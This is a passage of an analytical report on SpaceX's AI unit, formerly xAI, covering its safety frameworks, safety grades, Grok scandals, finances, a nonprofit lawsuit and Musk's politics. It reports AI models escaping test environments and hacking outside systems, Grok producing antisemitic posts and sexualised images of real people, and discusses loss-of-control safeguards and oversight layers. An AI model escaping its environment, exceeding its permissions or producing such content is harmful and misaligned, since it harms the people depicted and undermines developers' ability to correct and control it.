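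The law also largely explains why the framework exists. xAI finished the December version two days before California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect, and stated in it that the framework complied with the act. The June version borrows its terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer with no fear of superintelligence would have had to publish something similar, so the framework is weak evidence that Musk's warnings shaped the company.

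### Loss of control in the framework

The June framework defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. To prevent this, xAI trains models against deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), tests AI agents in closed environments, and monitors models after release. The framework also mentions methods for overseeing models as they grow more capable. These measures are sensible, but the company writes, as it did in December, that it is still working towards more realistic tests.

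xAI nevertheless calls the exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". Its example of such speculation is a superintelligent system that "hypothetically might escape the control of its developers". So his company's official document treats as a hypothesis what Musk, by the reports of his August talk to Cursor's staff, considers inevitable.

The word "speculative" is defensible, since lawyers write cautiously and nobody can specify in detail how a superintelligence would escape. The more important problem is that the framework has no plan for the future Musk expects. Its safeguards are meant to keep people able to correct a model or turn it off. If Musk is right that people will lose this ability, the company needs a way to check beforehand that a model's values are good, and the framework includes no such test.

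Other developers have not solved this either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored their published frameworks and found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Most companies described open research questions instead of safeguards, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

### What the rivals publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at least connect test results to named levels of danger. OpenAI, for example, treated GPT-5.5 as "High" in biological and cyber capability but below "Critical", and published its reasons. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, but not the higher level that the alert is meant to precede. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 needed stronger protections against helping with known biological weapons, but that it could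 not yet replace the company's senior researchers.

xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 gave test scores and compared them with those of other models, but assigned no level of risk. These comparisons come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose reviewers also complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's testing. The company had published nothing on whether Grok could do AI research. That is a serious gap for a company whose founder fears superintelligence, because a system that could improve AI by itself might get there quickly.

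OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four dangers that xAI listed in June. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months and, in some cases, getting an outside review. It also has an officer responsible for its policy.

All three companies, along with Meta, have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI's leadership can override its own safety advisers, and reviewers couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind has the authority to halt a release. The voluntary system had begun to erode before governments built anything durable to replace it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Musk could fairly argue that his rivals' better written safety policies may not restrain them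 in practice, but that wouldn't show that his company is safer.

### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, which Musk once helped to fund, published the Index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best against fixed standards. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

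| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | F (0.65) |

xAI came seventh, ahead of only DeepSeek and Mistral. Six months earlier it had been fourth, with a D. It narrowly missed a D- this time, so the letter F exaggerates its distance from the two Chinese companies just above it, which scored 0.87 and 0.88. The distance from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind is large in every area.

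Musk would struggle to dismiss the panel as hostile, because it included Stuart Russell, the expert witness his lawyers had called against OpenAI two months earlier. The institute kept individual grades confidential, so the public doesn't know how Russell graded xAI or whether he graded it in every area.

The company has stronger grounds to object to the evidence, because some of it was out of date. The panel graded the August 2025 framework, although xAI had replaced it in December, and stopped collecting evidence before the June version took effect. It also judged Grok 4.1, which is now more than a year old. However, the panel's main criticism of the framework was that no one had clear authority to act on it and no group audited or oversaw the company's decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The later versions assign "risk owners" to look for dangers and reduce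 them, but don't appear to name anyone who can block a release.

Companies also lose marks for staying silent, and the institute concedes that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. This was the first time since the Index began that xAI did not return the questionnaire, which five of its competitors did return. Answering 35 questions would not have made xAI fall behind them, so competition doesn't explain why it skipped this precaution.

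None of the nine companies scored above a D+ on existential safety, the area closest to Musk's warnings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher than the rest because of their research records and support for outside researchers, not because they had a convincing plan. The panel found little sign that xAI was engaging with the subject. It also noted a gap between what Musk says and what the company does. Apart from his personal support for SB 1047, xAI had been largely silent on AI policy.

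### Safety documents and staff

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) explained why that matters: if a developer's tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it may need extra safeguards before the public can use it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied to critics that the company had in fact tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release. By then anyone who wanted to misuse the model had been able to try.

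Grok 4.1 had a model card from the start, which was an improvement. When SpaceX introduced Grok 4.7 in September 2026, it announced new safeguards and said the model had set records on LatchBio and HackerBench, as Deutscher reported. Both benchmarks test whether a model blocks malicious requests about biology and hacking. Good results matter because a chatbot that helped someone release a virus could cause a great many deaths. But the benchmarks don't test whether a model would deceive its makers or resist being switched off, and a model could do either while refusing every malicious request.

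The Index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. The company may still have had one, because companies listed their teams in a questionnaire that xAI did not answer. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which did answer, reported at least ten technical staff working on safety, and OpenAI listed separate groups for subjects including alignment, interpretability and dangerous capabilities.

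Reporting from inside the company supports the panel's impression. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people in senior safety and model-behaviour roles had left xAI within a few weeks, from a team already small by industry standards. Its unnamed sources said Musk had also complained about restrictions on Grok's image generator. The sources may have had grievances, and SpaceX may have hired replacements since. Even so, nobody has described the unusually large safety team one would expect if Musk's estimate of the danger governed the company's priorities.

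### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok's most notorious failures involved the text and images it produced in public. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The company promised stricter review of such changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

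On 8 July 2025, less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". The company deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. On 12 July it apologised for the bot's "horrific behavior", which it blamed on a software update rather than the underlying model. The company said the update had, for 16 hours, given the bot outdated instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, which led it to give extremist replies to extremist posts. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

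A Turkish court ordered a block on some Grok posts that had insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission. But on 14 July, six days after the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts for other developers.

### The sexualised images of early 2026

At the end of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

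Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. He said Grok refused illegal requests, and that if someone tricked it into doing something unexpected, the company fixed the bug immediately. He had earlier warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He put the blame on users, who deserve much of it, but that doesn't explain why a company would release an image editor on a huge social network without first checking whether it would undress strangers, an obvious thing for people to try.

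On 9 January the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still misuse it. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing for anyone on X. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation. California's attorney general opened one on the day of the announcement, and the European Commission opened another on 26 January. The Index panel cited the images in giving xAI its F for current harms. Swift (2026) reported in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* that SpaceX later disclosed a wide range of legal and regulatory risks around Grok in a securities filing.

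### What the failures have to do with extinction

Neither failure was a step towards human extinction, because Grok wasn't pursuing a plan of its own and the company could correct it within hours or days. The image scandal wasn't even a loss of control, since Grok produced what users asked for. The images harmed people whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, but a company that prevented all such images could still build a system that killed everyone.

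The July 2025 posts are more relevant to alignment. A few lines of instructions changed Grok's behavior in a way the company neither intended nor foresaw, and it found out after the public did. The mistake led to disgrace and an apology in the case of a chatbot, but the same kind of mistake might be permanent in a system that its makers could no longer correct.

In its December framework, xAI presented Grok's exposure on X as a safety measure. Anyone can see what the bot writes and the company can respond quickly, which xAI called "an accelerant" for finding and reducing risks. This works for some faults. For example, users noticed the antisemitic posts almost at once, and the company removed the cause. But the method relies on harm happening in public and being limited enough for people to survive and learn from it. Musk argued in 2017 that AI should be regulated before it does harm, which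 counts against his own company's method.

The failures also bear on Musk's claim to be the safer builder. OpenAI and Google don't have clean records either, as they face lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots. But Musk has to show that his company is safer than they are, and in both Grok cases it failed at tasks much easier than aligning a superintelligence.

### The White House Accord

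Musk made a new safety promise when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

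- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that the company acts on them

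The concern about hacking was topical because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models under test got into outside systems or went beyond their test environments. Mascellino mentions no such disclosure by SpaceX. Grok may have behaved better, or the company may have looked less carefully for such incidents or disclosed less of what it found.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, similar to the meetings between rival laboratories that Musk had proposed in July. The four layers don't include his plan for mutual inspections, but an independent auditor may be an improvement on it because the auditor would have no competing model.

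No law enforces the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Basu (2026) calls this reference vague in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

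For SpaceX, the first two layers mostly repeat what the June framework already promised. The outside auditor and the board committee would be a change, because the Index had found that xAI had no body to audit or oversee its safety decisions. They would also limit Musk's control, since an independent committee might tell him to hold back a model he wanted to release.

SpaceX does not appear to have announced either by early December. It may have acted privately. Neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions a deadline or a duty to publish, and two months is not long to hire an auditor for a frontier model. Constantin described the pledge six days after the signing but reported no steps by SpaceX to carry it out. Now that SpaceX's shares trade publicly, its filings should eventually show investors whether the board has such a committee, though probably not whether the committee has ever stopped a release.

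## What the name is worth to SpaceX

SpaceX was presenting itself to investors as an AI company months before Musk called it a superintelligence company. The prospectus for its stock market listing, published in May 2026, claimed a potential market of $28.5 trillion, 93% of it from AI, mostly software for businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Satellite internet, mobile service and rockets made up the remaining $2 trillion or so. The total assumes one company wins every possible sale, so it isn't a forecast. But it shows that SpaceX wanted investors to pay mainly for its AI business, and "superintelligence", a grander word for AI, suits that pitch.

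### The purchase of xAI and the listing

SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares on 2 February 2026. *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time* (Lange, 2026) values the combined company at $1.25 trillion. xAI had taken over X the year before, so SpaceX acquired a social network along with Grok. Because Musk controlled all three businesses, SpaceX restated its past accounts to include xAI and X, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its 2025 results therefore include AI losses from when xAI was still separate.

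Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that SpaceX as a whole lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion. The AI business, including X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. Few of its users paid. Social Media Today, citing the filing, reported that Grok's own paid plans had about 1.9 million subscribers and X's had 4.4 million, or less than 1% of X's users.

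Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* found that AI terms made up 47% of the prospectus's language about particular segments, and that seven of the prospectus's twelve growth strategies concerned AI. Yet excluding X's old advertising business, AI had brought in only 6.7% of revenue. Investors were buying a profitable satellite internet service along with an expensive AI business that they hoped would grow.

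SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June at an offer price of $135 and peaked at $211 within days, according to Fortune (2026). By 4 August they had fallen to $125.33. *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (Axios, 2026) described investors as waiting for Musk to deliver advances in AI. Whatever Musk believed about the dangers of AI, he had a commercial reason that summer to make the AI business sound impressive.

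### Where the AI money comes from

SpaceX's AI revenue rose from $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $2.56 billion in the second, which was 247% more than a year earlier. Most of the second-quarter revenue came from renting out computing power, which SpaceX had hardly done before. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that cloud contracts signed during the quarter supplied $1.6 billion. The rest was advertising, for which Lange gives the figure, and other revenue, including Grok subscriptions.

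| Source of AI revenue, April to June 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New contracts for computing power | $1.6 billion | 63% |
| Advertising on X | $0.37 billion | 14% |
| Everything else, including Grok subscriptions | $0.59 billion | 23% |

The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* slightly overstated the case in attributing the AI revenue "almost entirely" to renting out chips. The phrase fits the growth in that revenue better than the total. A 247% rise implies revenue of about $740 million a year earlier, so the new contracts account for nearly nine-tenths of the increase.

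The main customers are Musk's competitors. Anthropic signed a contract in May and Google in June. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to the prospectus cited by Fortune (2026). That would be $15 billion a year, nearly five times what the whole AI business earned in 2025.

It is hard to tell how secure the money is. SiliconANGLE put contracted sales from all the quarter's cloud agreements at $14.1 billion, but Anthropic's payments alone would exceed that within a year. SpaceX may be counting only the sales that customers can't cancel. If so, much of the expected income depends on Anthropic continuing to want the computers.

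In the third quarter, AI revenue nearly tripled again to $7.56 billion, more than half of SpaceX's total of $14.6 billion. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the growth to computing leases, Grok and the purchase of Cursor. If Anthropic paid its full rate throughout, it supplied $3.75 billion, or about half of the AI revenue. The segment that includes Starlink earned $2.37 billion of SpaceX's $2.79 billion operating profit, leaving about $0.4 billion for AI and rockets together. AI alone had lost $1.26 billion in the previous quarter, so the AI business had improved a great deal.

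The improvement required enormous spending. SpaceX's capital expenditure was $19.6 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. In the second quarter it was $18.4 billion, including $15.8 billion for AI, about six times its AI revenue.

Morningstar argued that if Grok were SpaceX's lasting advantage, Anthropic would be the last company SpaceX would rent Grok's training servers to. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a developer that expected to win with its own model would want the computers for itself. But SpaceX may have had more capacity than it could use. Google also sells computing power to rivals, and that doesn't show that Gemini is worthless.

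The rentals fit less well with Musk's argument for racing. He reportedly told Cursor's staff in August that SpaceX had to build uncontrollable AI before other companies did, while he was supplying computers to Anthropic, which he thought was in the lead. If beating Anthropic were a matter of human survival, $1.25 billion a month would be a poor reason to help it. He could answer that Anthropic would have found the capacity elsewhere and that its money pays for Grok. He also considers Anthropic's people well-intentioned, so he may not mind much if they stay ahead. Each of these points makes it seem less urgent for SpaceX to be first.

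### Cursor and the data centres in orbit

SpaceX agreed in the second quarter to buy Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, for $60 billion, more than three times SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Cursor gave SpaceX a product that businesses already used, which the chip rentals could not. Since most of the market claimed in the prospectus was software for businesses, the purchase supported the pitch more than any change of name did. SpaceX completed the purchase in mid-August, so its third-quarter results include only about six weeks of Cursor's sales.

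SpaceX plans to put AI data centres in orbit, potentially on up to a million solar-powered satellites. It told investors that nobody had operated such a system, that failed parts would be hard to repair, and that the economics at scale depended on its Starship rocket becoming fully reusable. Cheaper energy on the ground could also remove the advantage of putting data centres in orbit. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) found these warnings far more cautious than the vision Musk had presented in public. The plan gives a rocket company a reason to be in AI, but the revenue so far comes from computers on Earth.

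### Sales and the share price since October

By the time SpaceX reported its third-quarter results on 20 October, sixteen days after Musk's posts, it had renamed the AI segment "Super Intelligence", so the new name is in its accounts as well as its marketing. But the quarter ended on 30 September, before Musk agreed to the change, so customers had paid all $7.56 billion to a business with the old name. Results for the last three months of 2026 will be the first full set from after the renaming.

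Even those results won't show much about the name, because Anthropic agreed to its payments in May and needs computers whatever SpaceX calls the unit that owns them. A better test would be whether more businesses buy Grok through the partner network launched in October, but any increase could come from Cursor's existing customers.

The share price is no more informative. Lange reported on 6 October that the shares stood at $173.94, up 19.57% in a week, but Musk announced the name on a Sunday, so at most two days of that week's trading came afterwards. To isolate an effect, someone would have to compare SpaceX's shares with those of other AI companies in the hours after the announcement, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. No measurable effect on sales or the share price is known.

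Lange himself thought a new label does not change revenue, margins or capital spending. Competitors' behaviour supports this, since the leading AI laboratories had not relabelled their models, although they could have used the word "superintelligence" for free. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose customers include most of the industry, did use the term, but for data centres, which he called "super intelligence factories". If the term reliably attracted customers or investors, more companies would presumably have adopted it. Some may have avoided it because of its association with Trump, which would be a disadvantage for SpaceX too.

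Federal agencies supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, so it had a strong commercial interest in the government's favour that most AI developers lacked.

### What SpaceX told investors about catastrophe

American securities rules require a prospectus to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky. The Supreme Court has defined a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, materiality depends on both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. Musk has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI goes badly wrong, and by that estimate the risk would easily be material.

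Two of SpaceX's risk factors deal most directly with what its AI might do. In one, the company warns of deepfakes, bias, sycophancy and "AI deception", describes investigations into sexualised images made with Grok, and says that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry heightened risks. In the other, it warns that people have used AI for cyberattacks and for activities that threaten others' safety, and that SpaceX may not find every fault before harm occurs.

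Neither passage mentions human extinction or an AI that its makers can no longer correct. The phrase "loss of control" appears in the risk factors, but in a warning about rockets re-entering over populated areas. Yet xAI's safety frameworks treated loss of control of AI as a main danger both before and after the listing.

A lawyer could defend the omission. The same rules discourage companies from listing generic risks that would apply to any business, and human extinction would affect every business. Shareholders couldn't avoid that risk by selling SpaceX and buying shares in another company.

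That defence doesn't cover catastrophes that most people would survive. If Grok escaped its makers' control and caused a disaster, SpaceX could face ruinous claims or an order to shut the system down, while the brewery would carry on. SpaceX does warn about lawsuits and government restrictions, but in these passages it mainly blames faulty answers and misuse of the product. The passages leave out the danger Musk made famous, an AI with aims of its own.

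This doesn't show that Musk disbelieves his own warnings. Lawyers draft risk factors, and the ones who tempered his hopes for orbital data centres may have thought his fears just as speculative. But companies usually list too many risks rather than too few, because disclosing a risk gives them some protection if shareholders sue, so it is a little surprising that nobody added a sentence about the danger Musk is best known for warning about.

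Investors who worried about it anyway could do little. Musk's special shares carry ten votes each and let him elect a majority of the board. Because one shareholder controls SpaceX, it can claim exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance rules, and it told investors that it would. The independent board committee promised in the White House Accord would report to a board whose majority Musk can choose.

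### Whether warnings work as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts the sales pitch for a technology and turns its promises into threats. For instance, someone who warns that an app can control its users' minds has taken the seller's word that it can. Vinsel was complaining mainly about academics and journalists, but the idea also applies to executives who warn about their own products. A person who hears Grok's maker say that AI could kill everyone may conclude that Grok is very powerful, which is a selling point for an AI product.

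This doesn't explain where Musk's warnings came from. He began making them in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. He had invested in AI companies by then but had no chatbot to advertise. It might still explain why he kept repeating them after 2023, since a sincere belief can become profitable later. A warning that works as good advertising can also be true, just as fire is a real danger even though smoke alarm companies profit from the fear of it.

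Fear may put off as many customers as it attracts. A business choosing software to handle its accounts wants something dependable, and might hesitate to buy from a company that expects to lose control of its future AI systems. SpaceX told investors that adoption of its AI products could slow if it didn't address concerns about responsible use and the public lost confidence. It also said governments might restrict AI if people came to see it as very disruptive. The YouGov poll from the week of Trump's order gives little sign that the public finds the new term attractive.

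Investors are more likely to respond to the name than customers such as Anthropic, which rents computers because it needs them, whatever Musk says about extinction. Shareholders are paying for profits that may be many years away, and a technology powerful enough to threaten humanity sounds as if it could also take over a $26.5 trillion market. Even so, SpaceX made that case in its prospectus almost without relying on Musk's fears.

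The renaming is a poor example of criti-hype because it lacks the criticism. In his posts of 4 October, Musk called SI "better" and SpaceX a superintelligence company, without mentioning any danger. On the day Trump signed the order, he told reporters that it was "worth highlighting the positive benefits" of the technology, according to Lange. The new name suggests enormous power without the danger, which makes it ordinary hype. The word "superintelligence" still sounds alarming to anyone who remembers Bostrom's book, but investors who have never heard of him can take it as a boast.

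### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Warnings can also create legal risk. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco Superior Court, and asked a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the complaint relies on documented cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' own acknowledgments that their technology might someday destroy humanity. Her examples of these warnings include Musk telling Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

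The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include the development of AGI or superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves or their successors more capable. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, which is presumably why the nonprofits stress that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats.

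They also attack the premise of Musk's racing argument. They write that no other industry gets to treat its own unsafe products as "inevitable", least of all products "that could kill us all". Musk would answer that stopping one company wouldn't stop the rest. The suit partly addresses that objection because it seeks to stop five leading developers at once, though Chinese companies could continue.

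Executives' warnings are useful to the plaintiffs mainly as evidence of what the companies knew. A developer that has called its technology a threat to civilisation can hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable. But Musk's remark to Fox News was only about what AI in general could do. The plaintiffs will need evidence about particular systems and harms, and the cyberattacks are more useful for that. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) puts cyberattacks and biological weapons in its headline but not extinction, perhaps for the same reason.

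The new name might make SpaceX's defence slightly harder. The complaint lists SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. among the defendants, which suggests that SpaceX has changed legal names as well as its brand. A company with that name will find it awkward to deny that it is developing superintelligence. Its lawyers could reply that the government uses "superintelligence" for all artificial intelligence. The plaintiffs would therefore do better to cite the goal xAI announced in 2023.

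The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny reported that no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had filed a response.

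## The political setting of the new name

On 12 September 2026, 22 days before he agreed to the name SpaceXSI, Musk publicly backed a call to slow AI down. Trump rejected the idea within two days and was soon promoting the technology under a new name, which Musk then adopted. The sequence suggests that the renaming was politically motivated, but it does not prove that Musk had stopped worrying about AI.

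### From pacing to Super Intelligence

At 10 a.m. Eastern time that Saturday, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He used "pace" to mean deliberately slowing the rate at which developers make frontier models more capable, so that they would have more time between major advances to evaluate each model properly. Wheatley (2026) explained in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei was not asking developers to stop. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

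He asked the leading laboratories to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. He proposed that developers in democratic countries then coordinate their pace, and that a global agreement eventually include China. Until then, he wrote, American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones.

An hour later Musk quoted the essay on X and added, "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m., according to the timeline in Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Berkowitz wrote that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. More importantly, Altman said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, while Musk made no commitments.

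Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that weekend that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen, according to Duster's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

On Monday 14 September Trump went further and called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) names Musk, Amodei and Altman among the people Trump was pushing back against. But Anthropic was the only one of their companies Trump singled out, and he said his administration had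 stopped it from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

A week later, Trump was still dismissing the warnings and was using his new term to argue for going faster. On 21 September he said robots would not be attacking people any time soon and promised to speed up "super intelligence", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

At the White House luncheon on Super Intelligence on 29 September, Musk sat on Trump's left and Jensen Huang of Nvidia on his right. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also lists Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Google, Meta and Microsoft among the guests. Trump said that day that he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" that would be bigger than the industrial revolution. The United States and China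 had agreed the week before on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he did not want to cooperate much further, because America was ahead.

After the luncheon Trump announced the voluntary Accord and signed the order on terminology. Musk adopted the new term publicly five days later.

Critics can fairly point out that Musk took up the vocabulary of a president who had just rejected what Musk had endorsed. But the two men's known disagreement was about pacing, and a person can call the technology SI and still want to slow it down. Amodei sat at the same table and signed the same Accord without giving up his proposal. The headline on Pearl's article about the new name called Musk's change of vocabulary a full surrender to Trump, but any evidence of surrender would have to be in what Musk said about pacing afterwards.

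### What Musk has said about pacing since

Musk seems to have said very little about pacing since Trump rejected it. In *Dario Is Right* (2026), Grech, a writer on political manipulation, observed on 17 September that neither Musk nor Altman had defended it since then. Altman soon did, telling CNBC on the day of the luncheon, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." The day before, OpenAI had stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

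Musk promoted the technology's benefits to reporters that day. Since then he has mentioned its dangers, but there appear to be no reports of him calling for it to be developed more slowly.

Musk's closest reported remark on the subject since then was about Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reported on 11 November that he had made fun of the company's fears and suggested it might create the superintelligence it feared. The same criticism applies to Musk, who had founded a company to build what he feared. His mockery was a change in tone from September, when he had told his followers that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was right. But it doesn't show that he thought the fear unreasonable, because he could share it and still accuse Anthropic of making things worse.

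On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each made new proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Altman and Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only once they have shown adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). By 6 December no outlet appears to have reported a response from Musk to either proposal. Reporters may have missed one because he posts so often, and only six days had passed, although he had responded to Amodei's first essay within an hour.

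### Musk and Trump since 2024

Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, on the day a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. He spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in that year's elections. After the inauguration, he led the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which cut federal staff and spending. He left at the end of May 2025.

Musk and Trump fell out within days. Musk called Trump's main tax and spending bill an abomination, and Trump replied on 5 June that the easiest way to save money would be to end government subsidies and contracts for Musk's companies. Musk said SpaceX would start retiring Dragon, the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station, then withdrew the threat within hours. In July he announced that he was starting a political party.

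The quarrel between Musk and Trump eased in autumn 2025. They talked at a memorial service in September, and Musk attended a White House dinner in November. By October 2026, AFP was describing Musk as a Trump ally.

Musk attacked Trump over a bill he disliked even though his companies had a great deal to lose, so he doesn't simply repeat whatever the president wants to hear. But he also learned in June 2025 that Trump would threaten his contracts in public. He might well want to avoid a second quarrel, and adopting the president's favourite word is an easy way to please Trump.

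### What SpaceX has at stake

Few companies depend on the federal government in as many ways as SpaceX does.

| Interest | What the government does |
|---|---|
| Spaceflight | NASA pays SpaceX to fly astronauts and to develop a Moon lander; the military pays it to launch satellites |
| Grok | The Defense Department signed a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025; other agencies can buy access |
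| Launch licences | The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries |
| Satellite licences | The Federal Communications Commission authorises Starlink's satellites and radio frequencies, and would have to authorise data centres in orbit |
| Frontier models | Officials can ask to examine a model before release and can use export controls against it |

The spaceflight contracts are by far the largest of these by value. In April 2025, for example, the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 launches worth about $5.9 billion. The licences may matter even more, because without them SpaceX could not fly its rockets or run Starlink.

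In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company withdrew them until July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a nominally voluntary arrangement now works like a licence. SpaceX would want officials to treat Grok favourably under such a system. The administration has also used the term "Super Intelligence" for its own bodies. Giella reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a task force on Super Intelligence that has announced guidance on AI compliance.

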